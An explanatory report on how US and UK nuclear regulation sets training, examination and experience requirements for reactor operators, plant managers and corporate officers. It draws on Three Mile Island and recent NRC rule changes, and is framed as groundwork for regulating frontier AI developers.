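# Qualification requirements for nuclear plant managers and licensee boards, and what transfers to AI developers

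## Nuclear licensees, their regulators and the lesson of Three Mile Island

A nuclear power plant needs a licence, and the company that holds it, the licensee, is responsible for the plant's safety. Regulators and industry bodies set standards for the training, experience and knowledge of the people who run reactors, from control-room operators to company directors. The standards for operators are long and exact, with examinations, simulator tests and minimum months of service, while those for directors are short and general. People drafting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to borrow from nuclear practice. What they can sensibly borrow depends on what the nuclear standards require of people in each role.

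The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear plants in the United States, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates them in Great Britain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that governments may adopt.

### Why the licensee is responsible

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee keeps the prime responsibility for safety throughout the life of a plant and cannot delegate it. The duties of designers, manufacturers and contractors do not relieve the licensee of its own. The IAEA's list of the licensee's tasks starts with establishing and maintaining the necessary competences, ahead of procedures and equipment. The regulator must be independent of the licensee and competent to judge it, and nobody may build or start up a plant until the regulator is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate.

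The IAEA gives little argument for this division of labour, but the reasons for it are fairly clear. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each US plant, where the licensee employs several hundred people. That is enough to sample the work but not to run the plant. A regulator that took over responsibility would also end up judging its own decisions, and a licensee in trouble could always point to the regulator's approval. The drawback is that the company deciding whether its reactor is fit to run also loses money while the reactor is idle. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the company's people understand the plant and are willing to shut it down.

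Section 3 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 restricts British nuclear site licences to bodies corporate, rather than individuals, and forbids their transfer. If a larger group owns the applicant, ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) requires the applicant to show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority there, even if the parent supplies the money. The company still depends on the knowledge of its people. Prosecutors can charge a director or manager individually if a health and safety offence happens with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect, and a court can disqualify anyone it convicts from running companies. These penalties apply only after an offence, so they do not establish beforehand that a director is competent.

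### The safety case

A safety case is a licensee's documented argument to its regulator, with evidence, that a plant or activity is acceptably safe. The nearest US document is the safety analysis report. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the safety case as something the licensee writes and owns. The underlying analysis covers normal operation, possible failures and their consequences. IAEA principles require the licensee to repeat that analysis as the plant ages, as engineers modify it and as experience accumulates.

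For example, many reactors have a valve that lets steam out of the cooling system when the pressure climbs too high. The safety case has to cover the possibility that the valve opens and then fails to close. The claim might be that the fuel will stay under water even then. The argument would be that emergency pumps start automatically and replace the lost water, and the evidence would be calculations and pump tests. One of the assumptions would be that nobody will turn the pumps down.

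A safety case that is sound as a document can still fail in practice if the people in the control room do not know what it relies on. ONR rewrote its guidance on the subject in June 2026, partly to help licensees return their safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents. This implies that many had moved away from that purpose.

### From the control room to the boardroom

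The people whose competence is at issue range from reactor operators to company directors. A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior reactor operator directs the operators on a shift. In the United States both hold personal licences from the NRC. The plant manager runs the whole plant, including maintenance and engineering, and has a large say in when a reactor restarts after a shutdown. Above the plant manager, the chief nuclear officer is the executive in charge of all the company's reactors and divides staff and money among them. The chief executive may run a business that also generates electricity from other sources. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. Many of its members are non-executive directors, who do not manage the company from day to day.

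Titles vary between companies and countries, but mistakes take longer to show at each higher level of the organization. An operator's error may show within minutes. The effects of a board's decision to put off an expensive repair may take ten years to appear, and by then the directors who made it may have left. This makes people at the lower levels much easier to test. An examiner can put an operator in a simulator, jam a valve and watch what happens, but there is no comparable test for a budget meeting. Being harder to test does not make the upper levels less important. IAEA principles call for leadership in safety "at the highest levels in an organization", but that passage does not specify what a person at those levels has to know.

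### Two styles of regulation

A regulator can tell a licensee what to do, or set a goal and ask how the licensee will meet it. US regulation leans towards the first, prescriptive style. Under the NRC's *Task I.A.2*, part of a reform programme that began in 1980, an applicant for a senior operator's licence needed one year as a licensed operator and three months on shift as an extra person. Compliance is easy to check because both requirements are lengths of time.

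The UK regulates nuclear sites mainly by setting goals. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, whether the site holds a power station, a fuel factory or a store of radioactive waste. Most of the conditions, in ONR's own description, set goals and leave the specifics to the licensee. The condition on safety documentation is typical. It requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate" arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The licensee proposes what is adequate, and the inspector decides whether to agree. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* guide the inspector's judgement but are not a rulebook for the licensee. ONR also has wide latitude in setting the conditions. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* explains that the 1965 Act leaves ONR to decide which ones are necessary or desirable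 for safety.

Britain takes this approach partly because ONR oversees so many kinds of installation that writing a separate set of detailed rules for each would be slow and costly. The approach also puts the organisation under scrutiny early, because ONR can grant a licence before the applicant has produced the safety report that justifies the start of nuclear construction. Before granting the licence, ONR requires the applicant to show that it has a suitable site and an organisation capable of managing safety there.

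Each style has its own weakness. A licensee can satisfy a detailed rule without understanding the reason for it, and may do no more than the minimum. In a goal-setting regime, "adequate" is open to interpretation. The regime works only if the licensee is competent enough to make a good argument and the regulator is competent enough to recognise a bad one, so it depends more on the quality of people on both sides.

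The difference between American and British practice is one of degree. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of its training rules, the commissioners rejected a staff draft in 1991 because they thought it "highly prescriptive", and the rule they adopted in 1993 leaves each licensee to base its training on an analysis of its staff's jobs. In Britain, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation made wide-ranging recommendations in November 2025, and ONR expects that the government's response could bring significant changes.

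### Three Mile Island

The accident that did most to turn American attention from equipment to people began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it started in the non-nuclear part of the plant, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

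Cooling water was now escaping as steam, but the operators did not know it. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because designers had assumed that the vessel would always be full. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. That level was high, so they believed that water covered the fuel. Emergency pumps were adding more water, and the pressurizer was close to filling completely, which the operators had learned to avoid, so they cut back the emergency water. The main coolant pumps had started to vibrate as the pressure fell, and the operators turned those off too. The water level in the vessel dropped, and part of the core melted.

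The accident released little radiation. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above background, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, and it found no detectable health effects. The reactor never ran again, and removing the damaged fuel took until January 1990.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the fundamental problems lay with people, and not only with the operators. It judged that the equipment was good enough that, without the human failures, the major accident would have been a minor incident.

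The commission found that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal operation but paid too little attention to serious accidents. It had not given them a deep enough understanding to work out what was happening when their instruments seemed to conflict. The NRC's licensing standards were low enough that a candidate could fail the exam section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark.

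The law made the utility, Metropolitan Edison, responsible for that training, but the company lacked the expertise to provide it alone. It bought part of the programme from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, which took no responsibility for the quality of the whole programme. The commission found that the utility also relied on its suppliers and the NRC in other decisions that were legally its own. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the supplier pressed for clearer instructions to operators, but no such instructions had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979.

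The commission thought the NRC was preoccupied with equipment. After years without a serious accident, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction. The NRC's regulations had also grown so voluminous that companies focused on complying with them at the expense of thinking about safety, which is the standard complaint against prescriptive regulation.

Blaming the accident on people is perhaps too simple. An instrument that misreports a valve's position is a design fault, and better training would have had to overcome it. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, compared eight investigations and found that most investigators blamed a mixture of equipment malfunctions, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. It added that the NRC had known of many of these deficiencies for some time and had not considered most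 of them important.

Expert estimates suggest that Metropolitan Edison was not unusually weak. A panel that later estimated the benefits of better training for the NRC judged that only 15% of licensees had both good training and good performance by operating staff, 60% had room for improvement, and the remaining 25% were deficient, according to the NRC. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements.

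### What changed, and for whom

Most of the reforms came quickly. The NRC overhauled its requirements for operator training and staffing and expanded its corps of resident inspectors, which dated only from 1977. It began publishing periodic assessments of each licensee's performance, including how effective its management was, and NRC senior managers began regularly reviewing the plants that needed extra attention. Licensees improved the instruments and controls in their control rooms and set up programmes to prevent people affected by alcohol or drugs from working. They also had to report significant events to the NRC immediately and test their emergency plans several times a year. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police its own members. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training for operators and other plant staff,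 which eventually led to the 1993 rule.

The Kemeny Commission had also wanted the regulator to set higher standards for how licensees were organised and managed, including the kinds of expertise a company must have in-house. The reforms did less on this point. Public assessment could embarrass managers, and INPO later found ways to pressure executives, but none of the changes in the NRC's summary sets a qualification for a chief executive or a director.

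From 1 May 1980, the NRC required the highest level of a company's management to certify that each candidate for an operator's licence was competent and fit, but no one had to certify the same of top management. The question of senior managers' fitness came up again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, when their decisions received much more attention. How far up the management hierarchy do formal requirements reach, and what form do they take?

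## How US reactor operators are trained, examined and licensed

The US requirements for control-room staff are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Part 55 covers the personal licences of reactor operators and senior reactor operators. Part 50, which covers the plants, sets the minimum number of licence holders on each shift and lists the other staff whom the plant's licensee must train. Together, the two parts apply to staff up to about the level of the supervisor in charge of a shift.

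### Who can start the course

An engineering graduate who joins a US plant with a pressurized water reactor, the more common of the country's two designs, needs 18 months of responsible work at a plant of the same type before she can start training for a senior licence. This requirement comes from an eligibility summary on the NRC's website, which condenses the industry's own guidelines. Jobs in operations, maintenance, engineering and chemistry count, as does a job at company headquarters if it involves enough contact with the station to learn how the plant runs. Classroom time does not count. Experience on the other main design, the boiling water reactor, counts for two-thirds of its length, so a graduate coming from one would need 27 months. Someone with a degree in business or medicine needs 36 months and case-by-case approval.

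Candidates can start the senior course without a degree. A reactor operator with a high-school diploma can enter after 12 months of active duty at the same site. Operators from other plants need 12 or 18 months, depending on how similar the reactors are, and people who ran naval reactors need 18. Instructors who have certified at the senior level can enter after more than four years of teaching. Every candidate also needs time at the site, and the licensee decides how much by analysing what that candidate still has to learn.

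These minimums come from guidance, which does not bind a licensee as a regulation does, and they have changed over time. The 2000 edition of the NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants*, revised in 2019, recommended three years of responsible plant experience for candidates without an operator's licence, and let academic or technical training replace up to one of those years. A graduate therefore needed two years of plant work under the 2000 guide, compared with 18 months under the industry's current guideline. Neither document bases its minimum on evidence of how long the job takes to learn. The minimums probably serve to screen out obviously inexperienced candidates, leaving most of the selection to the examination.

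### Training, medical check and application

The course at the site usually lasts 18 to 24 months, so our graduate will have been at the plant for about three years before she takes the NRC examination. The licensee can let her complete up to six months of the required experience after the examination, but the NRC withholds her licence until she has done so.

Under Part 55, a doctor must examine an applicant for an operator's license when she applies and every two years after that. Her health must not be likely to impair her work or cause errors that endanger the public. She must also have made at least five significant control manipulations, on the plant or a simulator, that changed the reactor's power or reactivity (the balance that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away).

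### The examination

The NRC examination typically takes about two weeks and has a written part and a performance part. The written paper for a senior licence has 100 multiple-choice questions, 75 at the reactor operator's level and 25 at the senior level. The operator-level questions cover reactor physics, heat transfer, the plant's cooling and protection systems, radiation monitoring and procedures. The senior-level questions cover the conditions in the plant's licence, the reasons for its operating limits, fuel handling, and how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure in an emergency.

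Under the NRC's examination standards, a senior operator candidate needs 80% overall and at least 70% on the senior questions. Without the second threshold, a candidate could answer all 75 operator questions correctly, get 20 of the 25 senior questions wrong, and still pass. The Kemeny Commission had criticised the old examination for a similar flaw, which let candidates pass despite doing badly on emergency procedures. The present threshold applies to the senior questions as a group, so it does not guarantee a good mark on emergencies in particular.

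The performance part, which the regulations call the operating test, takes place in a simulator and in the plant. In the simulator, the candidate works with a crew as equipment fails, and examiners watch how she reads the instruments, directs the others and follows procedures. In the walk-through, an examiner asks her to perform individual tasks or demonstrate how she would do them. The NRC's draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, published in July 2026 as NUREG-1220 Revision 2, lists 16 conditions that operators should be able to diagnose and mitigate. They include losses of reactor coolant and of feedwater to the steam generators, both of which happened at Three Mile Island, as well as power failures and faulty nuclear instruments.

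The licensee may draft the written questions and test scenarios. Its staff know which faults are realistic at the plant, but this also lets an employer who has spent two years training a candidate help write the test. As a safeguard, the NRC reviews and approves the drafts. Its own examiners conduct the operating tests.

### Keeping the licence

An operator's licence lasts six years and is valid only for the plant or units it names. It ends early if the operator leaves the company or the company decides she no longer needs it, so she cannot take it to another employer as a doctor or pilot could.

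Throughout the six-year licence term, Part 55 requires the operator to take part in a continuous requalification programme. It runs in cycles of no more than two years, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. To keep the licence active, she must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter in a position that requires a licence. If she falls short, she keeps the licence but may not use it. Before she can return, the licensee has to certify that her qualifications are current, and she must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a tour of the plant.

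These rules are based on the assumption that competence fades. They are also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check a shift log. But an operator can stand five uneventful watches in a quarter and learn very little, so the simulator tests are also necessary.

### Who has to be on shift

A table in Section 50.54(m) of Part 50 sets the minimum crew for each shift. A site with one reactor needs two senior reactor operators and two reactor operators when the reactor is operating, and one of each when it is shut down. Two operating reactors need two senior reactor operators and three reactor operators if they share a control room, or three senior reactor operators and four reactor operators if they have separate ones.

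The section also requires a senior reactor operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licence holder to be at the controls. Someone with a senior licence must directly supervise any movement of fuel in the core.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC added another role, the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew understand abnormal events. During the accident, nobody on the shift had the job of working out what the conflicting readings meant together. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC let licensees either keep a separate advisor or give the role to a senior reactor operator already on the crew who had the specified education and training. The NRC's staff preferred the combined role. An advisor who works fewer than three shifts a quarter in the role should receive training on what has changed in the meantime.

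### Why senior reactor operators do not need degrees

In 1986 the NRC announced that it was considering a degree requirement for all senior reactor operators, and in December 1988 it proposed a rule in two versions. One would have required a bachelor's degree in engineering or a physical science for a senior licence. The other would have set stricter educational requirements for shift supervisors.

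The argument for degrees was based on accidents that the procedures do not cover. In such an accident, the person giving orders has to reason from the physics of the plant, and an advisor can help but cannot give orders. If that person had both engineering knowledge and operating experience, no advisor would have to persuade them.

Critics of the proposal worried about its effect on existing crews. Most reactor operators had no degree, so the rule would have blocked their main route to promotion, and some of the most experienced might have left. Graduates might have worked shifts only briefly before moving to office jobs. It was also unclear whether a degree made anyone better at running a reactor, given how much plant-specific training every operator already received.

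In August 1989 the NRC dropped the rule and issued a policy statement. It encouraged licensees, but did not require them, to help operators earn degrees, to seek college credit for their training, and to open management posts to them. Opening those posts would have brought operating knowledge into management, which the regulations did not cover. Today's eligibility routes reflect the same compromise, admitting both graduates who have never held an operator's licence and experienced operators who have no degree.

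### The systems approach to training

The NRC does not write the syllabus for the 18 to 24 months of training. It requires the licensee to derive one by a method called the systems approach to training. The agency's staff proposed it in February 1984, and the NRC's history of its training rules traces the idea to the Department of Defense. The definition in section 55.4 has five elements, which also appear in the new rules for advanced reactors, under *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations:

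1. The licensee systematically analyses the jobs that people will do.
2. From that analysis it derives learning objectives, which describe what trainees should be able to do afterwards.
3. It designs and carries out the training on the basis of those objectives.
4. It tests whether trainees have mastered the objectives during training.
5. It evaluates and revises the training according to how trained people perform in their jobs.

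The order matters because each step depends on the one before. If the job analysis leaves out a task, the training will have no objective, lesson or test question for it, and a candidate can get full marks without having learned it. The fifth element is the main way to discover such a gap, since it compares the training with what happens at work.

Under the July 2026 draft, NRC reviewers check whether each part of the process has the expected documents, and then whether the content is right. In one of the draft's examples, a licensee has a complete record of its job analysis but has wrongly marked a necessary task as needing no training, so the paperwork scores 1 and the content scores 0. Reviewers can also follow a single task through every stage, from the analysis to the lesson, the test and the later evaluation.

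### Choosing what to teach

A job analysis lists more tasks than anyone can formally train on. The usual way to choose among them is to rate each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency. On the draft's example scales, difficulty runs from 1 (very easy) to 5 (extremely difficult). Importance depends on the consequences of doing the task badly, from negligible to extremely severe. Frequency runs from 1 (less than once a year) to 5 (more than once a week).

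The draft's glossary gives one worked example, reading a thermometer, which might need no formal training because it is so simple. The table adds two tasks for comparison, with illustrative ratings for all three.

| Task | Difficulty | Importance | Frequency | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a thermometer | 1 | 2 | 5 | No formal training |
| Start a cooling water pump | 2 | 3 | 3 | Initial training |
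| Diagnose a leak of reactor coolant | 4 | 5 | 1 | Initial and continuing training |

Licensees commonly use a flowchart that applies the three ratings one at a time, because adding them up can mislead. The totals would be 8 for the thermometer, 8 for the pump and 10 for the leak, so the thermometer and the pump would rank equally although only one of them needs a lesson. Frequency can count for or against training. Someone who reads a thermometer every day gets plenty of practice, while an operator may never see a real coolant leak in a whole career. If a task is difficult and important, rarity is a reason to train more often. The NRC accepts other methods as long as the licensee chooses the criteria objectively and applies them consistently.

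The ratings should come from the plant's design documents, its safety analysis report and studies of how people interact with its equipment, so that training prioritizes the actions the safety case depends on. If the safety analysis assumes that operators will leave the emergency pumps running after a leak, leaving them running should rate 5 for importance, even if operators don't have to touch the controls.

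Next, the licensee breaks the chosen task down. For the coolant leak, it would specify the starting conditions, the critical steps, the knowledge those steps require and the standard for success. One learning objective might be to determine, given falling pressure and a high pressurizer level, whether the reactor is losing coolant, in accordance with the emergency procedure. Those are roughly the readings that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. An instructor can reproduce them in a simulator and see what the trainee does.

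Training is not always the right response to a mistake. Under the draft, reviewers should check whether the cause was a gap in knowledge or skill rather than faulty equipment, a poor procedure or workers' attitudes.

### The other jobs that require training

Section 50.120 extends the systems approach beyond the licensed operators. The NRC adopted it in 1993, after a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that policy statements did not fulfil an instruction from Congress. As set out in the NRC's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*, it covers nine categories of staff:

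- non-licensed operators
- shift supervisors
- shift technical advisors
- instrument and control technicians
- electrical maintenance personnel
- mechanical maintenance personnel
- radiological protection technicians
- chemistry technicians
- engineering support personnel

The requirement covers both employees and contractors in these jobs. Licensees of the existing large reactors can satisfy it by having INPO's board accredit their training programmes.

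The list does not include plant managers, chief nuclear officers, chief executives or directors. Section 50.120 mentions the licensee's managers only to require that they periodically check whether the training programme is effective. Under the industry's guidelines, the site vice president also chairs the board that decides whether a candidate's science degree is close enough to engineering. Section 50.120 requires no training for the people who make these judgements, although other provisions require some managers to hold a senior licence.

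The method may be part of the explanation. Under the draft guidance, a task should be observable, have a definite beginning and end, take a short time, and give consistent results when different people do it. Starting a pump fits that description, but deciding whether to postpone a costly repair takes months, and two competent boards could reasonably decide differently. A job analysis of a director's work would produce either very few tasks or trivial ones.

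The argument has limits. The rule covers shift supervisors and engineering staff, who also make judgements. The draft notes that some work is mainly monitoring and interpretation, and recommends newer methods for analysing what people have to understand when an observer can see little of the work. The five elements do not rule out asking what a director must understand before approving a maintenance budget, but US regulation does not require anyone to ask.

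### Part 53 and advanced reactors

The rules for operators developed around large reactors that need people to act in an accident. Many newer designs are supposed to cool themselves without help. On 30 March 2026, the NRC published a new set of rules for them, Part 53, which divides plants into two classes with different requirements for operators.

A plant is a self-reliant-mitigation facility if the NRC finds that its design meets five criteria in section 53.800. Such a plant should be able to limit the consequences of an accident without depending on its operators. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, where people still have to act to limit those consequences.

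Interaction-dependent plants keep operators and senior operators, each with a personal licence. Self-reliant plants have a single grade, the generally licensed reactor operator, who may work the controls and direct others at them. The regulation itself grants a general licence to anyone who meets its conditions. The NRC does not examine or license these operators individually, and the company does much of the work that NRC examiners do at other plants.

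Generally licensed operators also have fewer conditions to diagnose and mitigate. The draft guidance lists 16 for conventional licence holders, but its example for generally licensed operators lists four: the loss of a channel in the protection system, a malfunction in an automatic control that affects reactivity, a reactor trip, and a failure of nuclear instruments. The shorter list omits loss of coolant. These operators still need to understand reactor physics, the plant's safety features and its emergency procedures.

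This is reasonable if the design works as its analysis predicts. It also moves the burden of proof from the operators to the designers, who have been wrong before, as with the missing water-level gauge at Three Mile Island. In a self-reliant plant, an error like that could affect both the reactor and the decision about how much its operators need to know. Automation also changes the remaining staff's work. The draft guidance advises against copying task lists from older reactors and expects operators of automated plants to spend more time understanding what the machinery is doing and less time operating equipment by hand.

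Part 53's version of the training rule, set out in the eCFR's *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel*, replaces the nine categories with three broad groups: supervisors, technicians and other appropriate operating personnel. The last group includes people who provide engineering expertise to the shift, which preserves the function of the shift technical advisor without the title. Section 50.120 requires a new plant to have its training programme in place 18 months before it loads fuel, whereas Part 53 only requires the licensee to start early enough to have qualified people ready. Part 53 still gives shift supervisors as the only example of a supervisor and still mentions management only as the reviewer of the programme. INPO has not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors, so for now the NRC has to judge training for these reactors itself.

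The smallest reactors may get a separate set of rules, Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

### What the current rewriting has changed

Part 53 came during a much larger revision of the NRC's rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In September 2026, the NRC's chairman said the work would continue well into 2027, as Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

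Part 50 has already changed, but mostly in areas unrelated to control-room work. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use test data and analyses from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes this as the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the order. An earlier rule gave the agency more flexibility over mandatory hearings. Neither rule concerns training or the number of people on a shift.

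The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table the agency updated in March 2026, lists Part 55 under only two rules. One is the Sunset Rule, which took effect on 8 January 2026 and covers provisions in 39 parts of the regulations, including Parts 50 and 55. It gave certain provisions a conditional expiry date of 8 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). The NRC's July draft on training still treats section 50.120 and the operator rules in Part 55 as the requirements licensees must meet.

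The other could matter more to operators. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad set of amendments that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), they would, among many other changes, "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), dated 1 September, puts the final version at 31 March 2027. Until then the proposal changes nothing for a candidate like our graduate.

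## US experience requirements for plant managers and corporate officers

The NRC examines and licenses senior reactor operators, but it does not examine or license anyone to be a plant manager. Instead, it considers managers' experience when deciding whether a company is fit to hold a licence. The minimum experience requirements for managers come mostly from an industry standard, and there are fewer of them for positions above plant manager.

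### From the regulation to the job

The legal basis is one sentence in section 50.40 of the NRC's reactor regulations, which requires the NRC to find an applicant "technically and financially qualified" for what it proposes to do before issuing a construction permit or an operating licence. An electric utility applying for an operating licence is exempt from the financial requirement, but every applicant must be technically qualified. The sentence is binding, but it does not define "technically qualified", and it applies to the applicant as a whole, which is normally a company.

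Section 50.34 requires the applicant to describe its organization, how it divides responsibility and authority, and what qualifications it requires of its staff. A parallel provision covers combined licences, which authorize construction and operation together. Neither provision sets minimum qualifications for managers.

Regulatory Guide 1.8, the NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants*, fills that gap. It once recommended experience for operators too, but in the 2019 revision the NRC moved its guidance on operators' qualifications to its examination standards, so the guide now mainly covers other personnel. It describes one method that NRC staff will accept for meeting the regulations. Compliance is voluntary, and applicants can propose another method if they justify it.

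Most of the guide's minimums come from ANSI/ANS-3.1, a standard that the guide endorses with some exceptions. The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional association, writes the standard, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves it. The original 1971 edition was numbered N18.1.

The minimums become binding when they enter a plant's licence. An operating licence includes technical specifications, which the licensee cannot change without the NRC's approval. At Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska, section 5.3 of those specifications contains the qualification requirements for plant staff, according to Nebraska Public Power District's *Conduct of Operations*, a chapter of the plant's safety analysis report. A table in the chapter matches Cooper's posts to the generic job titles in the 1971 standard and in the 1987 and 2000 revisions of the NRC's guide.

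Old editions remain in use because the NRC does not impose new ones on existing plants. A licensee can keep using guidance that the agency accepted earlier, as long as its licensing basis (the set of commitments behind its licence) stays the same. NRC staff may not tell a licensee that departing from the current guide is a violation if the guide is not part of that basis. ANS has withdrawn the 1971 standard, but in 2022 it still answered a question about how to apply it.

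The 1987 revision of the guide shows which jobs the NRC was most worried about after Three Mile Island. ANS had rewritten its standard in 1981 to take account of the accident. The NRC adopted the new text for shift supervisors, senior operators, licensed operators, shift technical advisors and radiation protection staff. It kept the 1971 text for every other job, including plant manager.

### The minimums

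The table lists the main requirements for four management posts and the edition each requirement comes from. These requirements do not all apply at the same plant.

| Post | Edition | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | 1971 standard | 10 years of experience; no degree |
| Operations manager | 2019 guide | A senior operator's licence, unless the senior manager responsible for operations holds one |
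| Engineering manager | 2014 standard | A bachelor's degree in engineering or a related science and 4 years of related experience, including 1 year at a nuclear plant and 1 year as a supervisor or manager |
| Radiation protection manager | 1971 standard | 5 years in radiation protection at a reactor, of which training can replace up to 4 |
| Radiation protection manager | NRC guide as applied in 1977 | A bachelor's degree in science or engineering, or 4 years of equivalent training or experience, plus 5 years of experience, at least 3 of them in radiation protection |

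The NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Guide 1.8 on Qualification of Radiation Protection Manager*, a summary of its correspondence with Duke Power in 1977, contains the figures for the plant manager and the radiation protection manager. The NRC considered the 1971 standard inadequate for the radiation protection manager. That standard let someone with four years of training take charge of protecting a plant's workers from radiation after one year on the job. The NRC's guide required nine years of training and experience in total. A candidate without a degree could make up the first four years with work in radiation protection or nuclear operations.

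In 1977 the reactor engineer was the only person at a station who had to have a degree, so a plant manager without one could oversee the reactor engineer. The summary includes an argument against requiring a degree for the radiation protection manager, on the grounds that the skills come almost entirely from practical and supervisory work. The NRC later reached a similar conclusion about senior reactor operators.

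The figures for the engineering manager come from ANS (2022), which quoted the 2014 standard in reply to an inquiry. The minimums for a first-line supervisor of engineers, two levels below the top of the plant's management, are surprisingly similar, given how much the two jobs' responsibilities differ. Both jobs require the degree, four years of related experience and one year at a nuclear plant. The supervisor also needs three months on the site, while the manager needs a year of supervising or managing.

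The standard demands more of the person who leads the reactor engineers, the specialists in the behaviour of the core. That person needs two years in reactor engineering and an additional year at a nuclear plant. During their time at the plant, they must have taken part in the reactor engineering section's work during a fuelling or refuelling, the tests that follow it, a rise from 10% to 100% power, and two months of operation above 20% power. These requirements make it harder to qualify with an uneventful year.

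### Two candidates for engineering manager

Suppose a plant that uses the 2014 standard is considering a candidate for engineering manager. She has a degree in mechanical engineering and has worked in the plant's engineering department for five years, supervising six people in the last year. She meets every minimum, but supervision is the only one that she neither exceeds nor could meet with something else in her record.

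The other candidate has a doctorate in engineering and spent 15 years designing gas turbines, ten of them managing a department of 200. He joined the nuclear plant eight months ago. Even if the licensee counts all his turbine work as related experience, he does not qualify, because he is four months short of the required year at a nuclear plant.

A candidate who falls short of the minimum might still be the better manager. The minimum ensures that the person hired has a year of experience at a nuclear plant, but not that they would notice a weak assumption in the safety analysis. Operators who meet the minimums must also take an NRC examination, but engineering managers do not have to.

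The NRC reviews managers individually when it licenses a new plant. Under the draft review instructions in the NRC's *Operating Organization* (2014), the applicant submits résumés for managers and supervisors down to the shift supervisor, and a reviewer compares each one with the guide. Experience at a military nuclear power plant can count. If someone's experience is not entirely applicable, the reviewer weighs it against the demands of the post. Once a plant is running, the licensee applies the criteria when it fills a vacancy, and NRC inspectors can check what it has done.

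### What changed in 2019

Inspectors found that some plants had appointed radiation protection managers who did not meet the requirements. Others had made temporary appointments that lasted so long that they looked permanent. The NRC was concerned because this manager has to judge whether the plant's protection programme is working and make sure radiological safety gets the priority it needs. While deciding how to respond, its staff found that the 2000 revision had accidentally dropped some clarifications about the post.

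Revision 4, issued in June 2019, limits the temporary appointment of an unqualified middle manager to one year. During that year, the manager must have a direct subordinate who meets the requirements for the post and can help with decisions. A licensee may not get around the limit by appointing one unqualified manager after another. Our turbine engineer could therefore take the job temporarily, with a qualified direct subordinate, and would reach the minimum after four months.

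Like a shift technical advisor, the deputy cannot overrule the person in charge. The deputy also works for that person, although the one-year limit restricts how long this problem can last.

The revision also restored more specific requirements for radiation protection managers. Someone new to the role should first spend six months on the site to learn where the key equipment is and how it behaves. Much of a manager's experience should be relevant to supervising radiation protection work in the plant. A temporary replacement who does not meet the full requirements should at least have been a first-line supervisor of such work.

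Either the operations manager or the senior manager responsible for operations must hold a senior operator's licence at all times. At least one manager above the shift therefore has a control-room qualification, but it does not have to be the plant manager. The shift manager needs an active licence while directly supervising the plant. Under the older requirements at Cooper, the technical specifications do not require the operations manager to hold a current licence.

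The new limits are guidance, and the NRC does not expect existing licensees to adopt Revision 4 unless they change their licensing basis. The plants whose appointments prompted the revision could therefore continue under their older requirements, which had not prevented those appointments.

### Corporate officers

In response to Three Mile Island, NRC staff drafted guidelines on company organization in 1980 and later commissioned a fuller version from Battelle, a research organization. *Guidelines and Workbook for Assessment of Organization and Administration of Utilities* (Thurber, Olson and colleagues, 1986) found no single best way to organize a nuclear utility. Companies differed too much in size, finances and experience, and most of the existing research concerned other kinds of workplace.

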